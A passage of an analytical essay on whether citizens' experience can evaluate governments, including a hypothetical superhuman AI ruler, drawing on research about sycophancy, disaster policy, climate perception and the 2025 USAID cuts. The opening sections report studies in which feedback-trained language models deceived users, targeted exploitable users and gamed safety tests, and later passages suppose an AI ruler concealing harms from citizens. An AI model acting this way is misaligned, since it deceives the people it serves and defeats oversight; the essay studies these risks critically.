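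Such examples would matter less if a company could easily filter out manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried to do this with small models they had trained on simulated users' ratings. The models had learned to say that failed travel bookings had succeeded, and to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward bad advice, a model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and treated everyone else well.

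Adding ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes taught the model subtler manipulation. The researchers simulated the users and designed them to be easy to exploit, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does.

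A government that treated 98% of people well and exploited the other 2% would pass almost any satisfaction survey. A sample of 1,000 citizens would include about 20 victims. If those victims resembled the simulated users, they would say they were content too.

Newer proposals change what the training rewards:

- *RLHS* (2025) uses simulated hindsight, so that training depends less on first impressions of an answer.
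- Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Their case for it is mathematical, and the experiments they report measure the problem, not the remedy.
- *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour over several periods instead of one positive reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a model has learned to exploit and penalise it. An earlier system that learned from live users' reactions had brought gains, but also pressure towards reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the designers did not intend.
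- *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports progress from training models through debate in cases where an AI supplies the ratings.

Hindsight should work best for harms that people regret. It would help less with false beliefs, since most people in Sharma and colleagues' study who had acted on such beliefs still held them afterwards. Whoever simulates the hindsight also has to know how things would have turned out.

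Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but has not disappeared. This is encouraging, though the company is describing its own product. Anthropic also warns that removing sycophancy would not be enough, because some people will hand their decisions to an AI whether or not it flatters them.

### How people found the faults

A defender of the own-experience test can point out that every fault described here is public knowledge. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, researchers measured the damage, and companies have changed their training. The defender can argue that nobody should have been able to discover these faults if approval were as misleading as critics say.

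But in each of these studies the users' or raters' own opinions were mistaken, and the researchers mostly found the faults by looking at something other than approval. Wen and colleagues had an answer key. Cheng and colleagues had the verdicts of thousands of Reddit readers and could compare people who had received different replies. Sharma and colleagues used a model to examine more conversations than any user could.

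Users' discontent did help to reveal faults. Their complaints helped to expose the problem with the GPT-4o update, and their regret helped to identify harmful messages. No one discovered a fault in a chatbot because users were pleased with it, but the researchers learned a good deal by finding out what pleased them.

Some of these methods would still work under a superhuman government. Cheng and colleagues could see that a chatbot had sided with people whom thousands of readers thought were in the wrong, without being cleverer than the chatbot. Independent researchers could compare a ruler's advice on such ordinary matters with the judgment of people it had not advised, if there still were such people.

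An answer key would be much harder to obtain. Nobody could write one for the effects of a new tax over thirty years if only the AI understood the economy well enough to predict them. Examining the AI's internal workings for signs of deception is not a simple substitute. Wen and colleagues tried a technique that had caught almost every bad output from a model deliberately trained to misbehave. It did little better than guessing on their own models, which had learned to mislead people by accident.

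Christiano expected people to keep fixing such faults for some time by improving their measurements and adding restrictions, until the systems became too complex for people to repair by their own reasoning. In his discussion with readers, he said that the videos people used to judge an AI's behaviour might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that people with reasonably trustworthy AIs would quickly use them to undo manipulation. Christiano thought people would probably avoid a catastrophe.

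Shulman's reply depends on who controls the AIs that do the checking. Sharma and colleagues could reasonably use Claude to grade Claude because they could test its grades against human ones and because a chatbot doesn't run the laboratory that examines it. A superhuman government might run every laboratory and would have an interest in the results.

OpenAI also had an earlier version of GPT-4o and the power to restore it. The users who complained could not do this themselves, and they succeeded because the company agreed with them. If the AI were the government, citizens who noticed it was flattering them would need an institution outside its control that could restore an earlier version.

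## Disaster prevention, a warming climate and people not yet born

People who sent a cruel message written by a chatbot could regret it when the reply came. A family behind a flood wall gets no such signal, because the flood that would have wrecked their house never reaches them. Citizens notice little when a government prevents disasters, so one that neglects prevention may look just as good for decades.

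### Relief payments and flood walls

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for preventing disasters as well as for helping afterwards. They combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with county records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself at other elections, so a county's constant preference for one party could not produce the result.

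Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no measurable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so an extra dollar saved

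(0.00105 × $47.0 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) = $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = about $7.37

in a single cycle. A levee also protects people in later cycles. Healy and Malhotra counted each cycle's savings as worth about a third less than the one before, because levees wear out and the money could have earned interest elsewhere, and arrived at a total of about $15.

The estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13 for a single cycle. The government had probably paid for the most urgent projects first, so further spending would have saved less. But even the low end of that range is more than a dollar. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

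Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Voters ignored even projects that started and finished within one term, which suggests that they were not simply crediting a later president. They also took no more notice of large projects than of small ones. The best clue is that they rewarded relief only when it reached individuals as direct payments, not when it paid for things like clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so we cannot tell from the data whether voters would have rewarded such payments.

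A farmer who receives a cheque for a ruined crop knows what he lost and who paid him. But a family behind a levee experiences only a week of heavy rain, which doesn't tell them what the river would have done without the levee. These voters judged the government by their own experience, much as defenders of that test recommend, and it led them to reward the less useful spending.

Disasters can make prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents listed repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, which accounts for some of the drop but probably not all.

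### Voters who want prevention

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. They also asked people to imagine a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

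These people were judging invented governors, and their own taxes didn't go up. But Gilens and colleagues also found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put to voters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of referendums from legislatures in general. With so few cases the difference means little, but voters were clearly willing to pay for prevention.

The two studies are compatible. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters seldom hear about preparedness, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. In the survey, however, the researchers told people what each governor had done. Voters seem to want prevention without being able to tell whether they are getting it.

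Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, found something similar in southern Malawi, which floods almost every year. People chose between pairs of invented candidates for parliament whose records on floods varied at random. They preferred candidates who had worked on relief to those who had worked on preparedness. But if they learned that the preparedness had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief.

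Real voters in Malawi rarely learn how much flood damage was prevented, because somebody first has to work out how much the flood would otherwise have done. People can value prevention once an engineer explains it to them and they believe the engineer.

Voters may reward protection they notice in everyday life. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) examines a programme in Mexico City that helped households cope with water shortages. Neighbourhoods that received it supported the party that ran it more than similar neighbourhoods that did not. The researchers think this is because families depended less on inadequate sources of water, which they would notice whenever supplies ran short.

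### Twenty years without a catastrophe

Floods come often enough to give people occasional evidence about their levees. Rarer catastrophes may give a whole generation none.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government lets laboratories work on dangerous viruses with poor safeguards, and that this creates a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic epidemic. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99, so the chance of getting through 20 years is

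0.99^20 = about 82%

If 100 separate countries had this policy, about 82 of them would go the full 20 years without an epidemic. Their citizens would say that all was well, and they would be right about their own lives. But if an epidemic would kill 5 million people, the policy would cause an average of 50,000 deaths for every year that a country ran the risk.

Quiet years are only weak evidence that a policy is safe. A citizen who starts out thinking it equally likely that the policy carries no risk or a 1% yearly risk would learn little from each quiet year.

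| Years without an epidemic | Chance of this if the yearly risk is 1% | Citizen's belief that the policy is risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 47% |
| 20 | 82% | 45% |
| 50 | 61% | 38% |
| 100 | 37% | 27% |

After 20 years of safety, the citizen should still see a 45% chance that the policy is dangerous. Asking a million other citizens would not help, because they have all lived through the same 20 years.

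The dangerous policy may also be more pleasant to live under. Good safeguards cost money, and a careless government could use that money to cut taxes. In 82 countries out of 100, its citizens would be slightly better off than those of a careful government, and the own-experience test would favour the careless one. In the other 18, people would not find out that the policy was dangerous until the epidemic came.

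Experts can detect such risks earlier by inspecting laboratories and counting near misses. Citizens can also learn from other countries, since 100 countries with a 1% yearly risk each would together see about one epidemic a year at first. If a superhuman government ruled the whole world, citizens would have no other countries to learn from, and many of its policies might be too new to have a record of near misses. Handing power to an AI might itself carry a small yearly risk of disaster, in which case 20 good years would be weak evidence that the decision had been safe.

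### How fast unusual weather becomes normal

Other harms do arrive, but so slowly that people lose track of the change. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used Twitter posts to estimate how long unusual temperatures keep seeming unusual. They collected 2.18 billion posts from the mainland United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They compared counties and seasons where temperatures had changed by different amounts since the 1980s.

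People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year. When the same unusual temperatures returned year after year, the extra posts dwindled, and after about five years of unusual cold they disappeared. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People apparently judged the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

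Moore and colleagues also measured mood, using the positive and negative words in posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of repeated exposure. The weather still bothered people after they had stopped remarking on it.

Suppose the climate warms by 0.05 °C a year and people compare each summer with the summers of about four years earlier. Each summer will seem about 0.2 °C warmer than normal, which is far too little to notice amid the usual variation in the weather. After 80 years the climate will have warmed by 4 °C, but each summer will still seem only about 0.2 °C warmer than normal. Moore and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation using climate projections for the United States that assume high emissions. In these projections, temperatures throughout this century stayed only slightly above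 what people would have come to expect, and the weather would have seemed cooler than normal in about a quarter of years.

In a slowly warming climate, people can therefore still partly complete the first of the four steps, noticing how their lives go. They feel worse on a very hot day, but they find it much harder to notice that such days have become more common, so they have no reason to ask whether a government is responsible.

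Posts show what people find worth mentioning, which is not the same as what they would say if asked about the climate. Storms and wildfires may also be harder to get used to than average temperatures. But people learn less about the climate than one might expect, even from dramatic events. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports that people who had experienced more record-hot days in 2022 rated that year's heat as worse. Each such day changed the rating by less than a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale and had no clear effect on belief in climate change.

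According to *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on The Journal of Politics blog, a survey of more than 600,000 people after the German floods of 2021 found that exposure to the flooding hardly changed their concern about the climate or their support for the Green Party. *Flooding the vote* (2025) found that this average combined opposite reactions among people who had lived through the same floods. The floods made people who had not voted Green before four to five points more likely to do so, and made previous Green voters less likely to.

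Slow change is even harder to see across generations, because young people never knew the earlier conditions. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a review of studies of this effect, cites research in Alaska where far fewer young people than old people thought water quality had got worse. Some studies found almost no gap between generations, and older people may remember the past as better than it was.

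Records can make up for some of this. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes experiments in which people saw either a town's temperatures over the years or whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers had matched the trends in the two sets of data, but people who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more. They were responding to a chart, though, which depended on somebody keeping the records and choosing how to present them.

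### People who do not exist yet

Some present decisions will affect people born after every living voter has died. Carbon dioxide that a power station emits today will still be warming the planet centuries from now. Researchers could ask foreigners whom a government harms how their lives are going, but they cannot ask people who have not been born, so no improvement in surveys or voting rules could make the own-experience test cover everyone affected.

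Future people can judge today's governments only when it is too late to vote them out. Many of them will also have nothing to compare their lives with, because they would never have been born under different policies. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Who is born depends on exactly when particular parents conceive. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations it will have produced a different set of people. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

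Suppose a government exhausts a country's soil, and 200 years later the people there are poor but have lives worth living. None of them can say that a more careful government would have made their lives better, because different people would have been born under that government. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Parfit did not conclude that exhausting the soil would be acceptable. He thought that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those people are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. Judging a government this way means comparing two populations, one of which never exists, and nobody can do that by considering how their own life is going.

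### The Welsh commissioner for future generations

Wales has tried to protect future people by law. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, the first of its kind in the world, set seven national goals. According to *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, from the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), the Act aims to ensure that public bodies meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. The Auditor General checks how well public bodies apply this principle. An independent Future Generations Commissioner can formally review their conduct under section 20 of the Act, but cannot take them to court for ignoring it.

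It is hard to say what the Act has changed. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* cites free school meals for primary pupils and Wales ranking second in the world for recycling. Wales might have done both without the Act, and school meals mainly help children who are already alive. The commissioner, Derek Walker, also warned that Wales was not on target to meet its health, climate and nature goals, according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. The Welsh government replied that the Act had changed how it worked and thought about sustainable development.

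Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, was more critical. He found good examples, but concluded in a statement published by Audit Wales that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended".

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee published the most recent parliamentary assessment of the Future Generations Act, *Fit for the Future?* (2026), in March 2026. The committee called the Act radical and ambitious but found that its results were mixed, progress was too slow and few people knew about it. The committee's chair, Jenny Rathbone, said that public bodies were "still reaching for short-term fixes" (Senedd, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026).

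The Welsh government had rejected a recommendation from the Auditor General on how to encourage spending on prevention, and the committee asked it to reconsider. Even with a legal duty to consider the future, the government was apparently reluctant to commit to prevention. The committee also heard from citizens frustrated that the Act had not changed their lives. Their complaint is fair, since the Act is meant to help living people too, but it would be a poor way to judge whether the Act will protect people in 2100.

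The committee's main concern about the commissioner was independence. The Welsh government appoints and funds the office, and an accounting rule stops the commissioner from carrying money over to pay for section 20 reviews. The committee called this unacceptable. It recommended that the next government consider letting the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner, and letting the commissioner bring legal challenges.

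These changes would matter even more under a superhuman government, which could easily deprive such an office of money. But even an independent commissioner reviewing an AI's plan for the next century might not be able to judge whether it would help future people, only whether the AI had considered them.

### Grandchildren and forecasts

A defender of the own-experience test can reply that voters already represent future people, because they care about their children and grandchildren. Voters do sometimes pay to protect others. Healy and Malhotra note that in 2006 Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood protection, mostly for levees in the Central Valley. In Los Angeles County, which would gain little directly, 67% voted in favour.

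However, a voter can care about other people without knowing how their lives will go. A woman of 70 may care more about her granddaughter's life in 2080 than about her own comfort, but she cannot observe 2080 and has to rely on a forecast, for instance of sea levels or the national debt. If she believes a reassuring forecast, she will feel content whether or not it is true. Another grandmother who cares just as much but believes a different forecast may vote the other way. Neither woman could learn from her own life which forecast was right.

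Citizens who care about their descendants therefore depend on experts again, and under a superhuman government the best forecasts would probably come from the ruler. Citizens could check its forecast for next year's harvest, but nobody could discover an error in its forecast for 2080 until it was too late to act.

An AI government could have a stronger reason than a human one to prepare for disasters, provided that citizens could still remove it. Presidents leave office within a few years, often before anyone needs the levees they paid for. An AI might still be in power 50 years later, when citizens could hold it responsible for neglecting the levees as well as for its response to the flood.

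But until the flood came, a ruler that depended on approval would face the incentives that Healy and Malhotra found. It could win more support by letting a levee fail and compensating everyone generously than by strengthening the levee. It could also claim to have prevented a pandemic that was never going to happen. Citizens would be equally healthy whether the claim was true or false, so they would need independent scientists to check it.

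## The 2025 cuts to American foreign aid and harm to people abroad

Foreigners, unlike people not yet born, can say how a government's decisions affect them, but they cannot vote in its elections. In 2025 the United States closed most programmes of its Agency for International Development (USAID), which paid for medicine, food and other help in poorer countries. Only American voters could punish or reward the decision, though the people with most at stake lived abroad.

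### What the government cut, and why

USAID, founded in the early 1960s, had become the world's largest humanitarian donor. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump suspended foreign aid, apart from emergency food and military aid. On 10 March the administration announced it would cancel 83% of USAID's programmes, and by July it had dismantled the agency. According to Reuters' *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid* (2026), American aid payments fell from $72 billion in the 2024 financial year to $47 billion in 2025, and the government fired well over 10,000 staff and contractors.

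Trump had campaigned on cutting foreign aid, so the decision should not have surprised voters. The administration called existing health programmes "inefficient and wasteful" and argued that they had made other countries too dependent on the United States, according to the health research organisation KFF (2026). The administration now prefers time-limited agreements with foreign governments. The State Department replied to critics that the United States still spends more on health and humanitarian aid than any other country and that others should share the burden, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID and the deadly impacts* (2026). Relative to national income, however, it ranked 25th of 30 donor countries in 2023. One can also argue that a government's first duty is to the people who elect and fund it.

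### Estimating the deaths

The most widely quoted estimate of the harm comes from *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* by Cavalcanti, Ferreira de Sales and colleagues (2025), published in *The Lancet*. The researchers sorted 133 countries, year by year from 2001 to 2021, into four bands by annual USAID spending per person, from under $2 to over $7. They then compared each country's death rates between the years it was in different bands, adjusting for income, sanitation, health spending and other conditions. Death rates were 15% lower in the top band than in the bottom one, and 32% lower among children under five. With aid set to zero, their model produced about 92 million more deaths over the 21 years.

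They projected 14.1 million extra deaths by the end of 2030, with a range from 8.5 to 19.7 million, assuming that USAID funding would fall by 83% in 2025 and end completely in 2026. About 4.5 million of the dead would be young children.

Critics have first attacked the estimate that USAID prevented 92 million deaths. Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) calculates that only 79 million more people would have died if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level. But the world's population also aged, which alone would have raised the death rate. Allowing for that, the magazine's figure becomes 160 million, and USAID would have to account for 58% of it. The 160 million is not a strict limit, because AIDS was still spreading in 2001 and death rates might have risen without treatment, but 58% is still a very large share for one agency.

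A more technical criticism is that aid per person roughly doubled over the period while death rates fell in most places, so the model may credit aid with improvements that had other causes. A data analyst tested this in *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, using a simpler model without the study's control variables. The link between aid and lower mortality was weaker but still appeared when the aid bands were fixed for the whole period. When the analyst re-sorted the countries each year, so a general rise in aid could not move a country into a higher band, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

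A commenter correctly replied that dropping the controls makes a real effect harder to detect. Cavalcanti and colleagues also ran their model on deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect, and found no clear link. This supports their result, because a model that merely picked up general progress might well have found one. They say the study strongly supports a causal effect but does not definitively prove one.

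The cuts were also smaller than the projection assumed. A follow-up study from the same Brazilian institute, described in CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, put the loss of USAID funding at nearly 40%. It projected 9.4 million deaths by 2030 from all donor countries' current cuts, and 22.6 million if they cut much more severely. Reason treats the lower figure as a quiet retreat from the first projection. Some of the difference probably comes from the first study's assumption that USAID would lose all its funding.

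The Center for Global Development (2025), a research institute, used plainer arithmetic. It estimated that American health aid saves one life for every $3,457 and humanitarian aid one for every $17,837, then divided the cuts by those costs. Compared with 2024, spending on health fell by $3.1 billion and on humanitarian aid by $1.9 billion, which gives roughly

$3.1 billion ÷ $3,457 + $1.9 billion ÷ $17,837 = about 900,000 + 110,000 = about 1 million deaths

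Compared with 2023, the estimated toll is about half a million lives. The institute calls its figures for the cost of saving a life "ballpark estimates". The method ignores money from other governments, and it assumes that every dollar cut had been doing an average amount of good, although the administration partly protected life-saving programmes.

| Estimate | Period | Extra deaths | Main assumption |
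|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | 2025 | 1.0 to 2.5 million | USAID funding falls by 83% |
| Center for Global Development | 2025 | 0.5 to 1.0 million | Nobody replaces the lost money |
| Brooke Nichols's online tracker, as Reason reports it | One year | about 780,000 | USAID ends |
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | 2025 to 2030 | 8.5 to 19.7 million | USAID funding ends in 2026 |
| Follow-up study, as CIDRAP reports it | To 2030 | 9.4 million | All donors' current cuts continue |

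### What had happened by late 2026

Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Elon Musk, who led the effort to close USAID, have both said that nobody can link any deaths to the cuts, but this is not credible. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) reports on three children who died after the funding stopped, and whose parents said that the loss of medical services played a part. Associated Press reporters found that more babies and pregnant women were dying in Nepal after cuts to nutrition and prenatal care, and that children had died in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia after cuts to food programmes. *How Many People Did DOGE Really Kill?*, in the conservative Daily Wire, also accepts that people died, but calls totals in the millions worst-case guesses.

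The number of deaths is much less certain. UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that international aid for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, but that 32.1 million people were on treatment and fewer people were dying of AIDS. Malaria cases rose in southern Africa over two years, which allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) attributes to the climate as well as lost funding. In Burkina Faso, malaria deaths fell from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Reason reports that 46,365 people died in Egypt in May 2025, compared with the roughly 58,000 it says the *Lancet* model implied, but this covers only one month in a middle-income country.

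These totals don't measure the effect of the cuts, because deaths can keep falling and still be higher than they would have been with the aid. Some governments also spent more of their own money. Nigeria added $200 million to its health budget, against a loss of perhaps $500 million in American health aid. Someone who stops taking HIV medicine may take months or years to die, so some of the deaths caused by the cuts would not have appeared yet.

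Many of the front-line workers who lost their jobs because of the cuts had collected mortality data, so deaths became harder to count. The Center for Global Development concluded that any figure is guesswork without better data, but that there is little doubt many people have died. A toll in the hundreds of thousands for the first year best fits the available evidence.

### What Americans could notice

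The parents in these reports were about as well placed to judge as Aristotle's householder. They knew that a child had died, and some knew that a clinic had closed or a ration had stopped, but the parents could not vote in American elections.

Americans could notice almost no effect of the cuts on their own lives. Aid fell by about $75 per American over the year, or 20 cents a day, which would be hard to notice even if the government had refunded it. The main exceptions were the people whose jobs were cut. If 20,000 Americans lost their jobs this way, a poll of 1,300 adults would most likely not reach any of them.

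KFF asked 1,343 American adults about the cuts in April 2026. Only 58% knew that the administration had reduced foreign aid, and 36% said they didn't know enough to say. 59% said the administration's changes had harmed the health of people in developing countries, and 46% said the changes had made it harder to keep infectious diseases out of the United States. Respondents split almost evenly on whether the changes had a good effect, a bad effect or no effect on the budget deficit. KFF asked about effects on the country and the world, not on respondents' own lives.

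Answers differed by party. Among Democrats, 86% thought the changes had damaged health abroad. Among Republicans, 30% thought so and 28% thought the changes had improved it. The changes had also improved the deficit according to 66% of Republicans, although foreign aid had made up only about 1% of the federal budget. Democrats and Republicans had heard different accounts of the cuts, or believed different people, rather than experienced the cuts differently themselves.

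Most of them had also formed a view before there were any results to observe. In February 2025, KFF (2025) found that 67% thought closing USAID was likely to cause more illness and death in poor countries. On average, people guessed that foreign aid took 26% of the federal budget. After KFF told them it was about 1%, the proportion who thought the country spent too much on aid fell from 58% to 34%. In a June 2026 survey, support for aid rose from 54% to 70% once people had heard its cost and what it had achieved, though the Rockefeller Foundation, which commissioned the survey, favours aid.

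Those who objected to the cuts therefore relied on testimony and statistics. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said Musk had "possibly sentenced to death" 4.5 million children, which is the *Lancet* projection for children under five. Musk called him a liar and threatened to sue. Neither man could have settled the matter from his own experience. Americans also cannot tell from daily life whether an aid programme in Kenya wasted money, so experience could not show the administration's supporters that the cuts were wise.

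A defender of the own-experience test could reply that harm abroad eventually affects citizens at home. An Ebola outbreak was spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2026, and respondents to the Rockefeller survey were told that experts thought the American cuts were a significant factor in its rapid spread. If the disease reached Americans, they would notice it, but they would learn of its connection to the cuts from epidemiologists, and most of the people who died would still be Congolese.

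### Should everyone affected have a say?

One response is to change who judges, following the all-affected principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to the basic intuition that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are subject to forces they can hardly control.

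The best-known philosophical defence is Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). Goodin started from the problem that a democracy cannot vote on who belongs to it until somebody has decided who may take part in that vote, so its membership needs some other justification. Countries mostly decide membership by territory and birth. Goodin thought the best reason for grouping people this way is that neighbours' interests tend to be linked, and that this reason, applied consistently, would justify including people well beyond national borders.

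Suppose Americans vote on whether to double aid to Kenya. If the proposal passes, it affects Kenyans a great deal. If it fails, someone might say that nothing has changed for Kenyans, so they had no claim to vote. But the result may depend on whether Kenyans can vote, so nobody can use it to decide who should have voted. Goodin concluded that the principle of including everyone affected by a decision has to cover everyone whom the decision might affect. Across all the decisions a country could make, that means nearly everyone in the world.

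Defenders of bounded electorates reply that a principle for drawing boundaries between democracies is little help if it abolishes those boundaries. The political theorist Robert Dahl also held that people have no claim to take part in decisions that don't significantly affect them, so applying the principle consistently would take votes away from some citizens as well as give them to foreigners. Somebody would have to rule on who was affected by each decision, and that ruling would be as contentious as the decision itself.

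Another reply is that citizens have a special claim because they must obey the laws and pay the taxes, whereas an American budget does not require anyone in Kenya to do anything. People who receive help also do not normally get a vote on the helper's spending, and donors might give less if they did. This is a good argument against giving Kenyans a vote in American elections, but a weaker defence of stopping aid suddenly, because people had come to depend on the medicine and their governments had no time to replace it.

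Goodin (2011) thought there were remedies besides a vote, and argued in *Democratically Binding* that even an ideal democracy, open to everyone, should face some limits on what it may decide. A court or a treaty could protect foreigners from certain kinds of harm without making them voters.

The difficulty for the own-experience test is clear without settling the dispute about votes. Someone can believe that only Americans should decide American policy and still accept that Americans' contentment is no evidence of how Kenyans are doing. If the electorate should stay limited to citizens, premise 4, that the citizens who judge are everyone affected, is false for any government that can harm or help people abroad.

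### Minorities hidden in an average

Minorities within a country do have a vote, and they feel the harm themselves, but the majority can outvote them. A survey average can also hide them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone in a country rates their life at 7 out of 10. A new policy raises 95% of people to 7.2 and lowers the other 5% to 4. The average rises to

0.95 × 7.2 + 0.05 × 4 = 7.04

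The policy would pass a test of average satisfaction, and it would win a vote by 95 to 5 if people voted based on their own lives.

Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each person's vote on a decision in proportion to how much it affects them. In the example, each member of the minority loses 3 points and each member of the majority gains 0.2, so a minority member's vote would count 15 times as much. The minority would still lose, with a weighted total of 5 × 3 = 15 against the majority's 95 × 0.2 = 19. When people vote for their own interests, this rule gives the same result as adding up everyone's gains and losses, so it protects a minority only when its losses outweigh the majority's gains.

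Minorities can do more than foreigners to make others aware of what has happened to them. They can speak to their neighbours, sue, and appear in the newspapers, as the falsely accused Dutch families did. As with famine relief in India, the check then depends on comfortable people learning about those who are worse off. Publishing figures for the worst-off 5% beside the average would help, but only if somebody had counted that group separately.

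### A ruler rewarded for its own citizens' contentment

A superhuman government that stayed in office by keeping its citizens content would have no political reason to spend money on foreigners unless its citizens cared about them and knew how they were doing. It could save a life abroad for $3,457, according to the Center for Global Development's figure for health aid, but it would gain more approval by spending the money on something voters could see. Human governments already face this incentive. A more capable ruler could find many more ways to act on it, such as moving polluting factories or dangerous experiments to places where none of its citizens lived.

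The polls suggest that many citizens would object if they knew. A ruler could respond by treating foreigners better or by making sure that its citizens heard less about them, and the second might be easier. In 2026 more than a third of Americans couldn't say whether their government had cut aid, even though the country has a free press. Journalists learned of deaths in Nepal and Somalia because they could go there and aid workers and parents would talk to them. If an AI ran aid programmes with few human staff, fewer people could tell reporters what had changed, and the AI might also compile the mortality figures.

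The ruler would have a reason to avoid angering a well-armed neighbour and to stop an epidemic that might cross the border, so foreigners who could hurt its citizens would be safer. It would have the least reason to protect people who were poor, distant and unable to retaliate.

A government might also raise its average satisfaction score by changing who counted as a citizen. In the invented country, removing the unhappy 5% from the electorate would raise the average from 7.04 to 7.2 without improving anyone's life. Surveying everyone in the world would remove this advantage and include the people abroad whom a government might harm. The survey would still have to account for the dead, because a policy that killed the least satisfied people would raise the average among the survivors.

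## Proposals for government by AI judged on its results

An AI ruler could improve its score by removing unhappy people from the electoral roll only if it could decide what counted as success. Some defenders of government by AI would leave that decision to humans. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) describes a system in which citizens choose society's goals and an AI makes policies to achieve them. He calls his defence shallow partly because it leaves out problems such as bias, and he did not think the AI of 2020 could do this.

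### The magical decision box

Sætra's argument has three premises. The first is that politics should start by finding out what a society values, and that policies should be judged by those values. The second is that society should carry out the policies that do best by that standard. The third is that in some areas, including engineering and complex economic questions, AI is better than humans at finding and carrying out such policies. He concludes that AI should have the power to do so.

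He then imagines a society that discovers a box of unknown origin. People give the box goals and limits, and it produces policies. In rigorous tests, these meet the goals much better than human experts' policies, and nobody has found a major error. Nobody can work out how the box reaches its decisions, even in hindsight.

Sætra considers five objections to letting such a box make policy. Two of them are that people may need to take part in politics to be satisfied, and that they may not accept a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra answers that most citizens of modern democracies already leave decisions to politicians and officials. Under his system everyone could still debate society's basic values, and he thinks those debates would be easier to follow than debates about policy. He also hopes technology would let more people take part. In a project called WeBuildAI,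 members of the public helped design the algorithm that ran deliveries for a food donation service. The service became more efficient, and people thought its decisions were fairer.

The answer on participation depends on separating the goals citizens set from the policies an AI chooses, which is hard. Sætra suggests that an AI could choose the best response to a pandemic, given how much risk a society will tolerate and what it will give up to reduce that risk. Citizens would have to say in advance how many weeks of closed schools they would accept to prevent one death per 100,000 people. Few people could answer that before living through a closure, and there would be thousands of similar questions. If the AI guessed the answers, it would be setting many of the goals itself.

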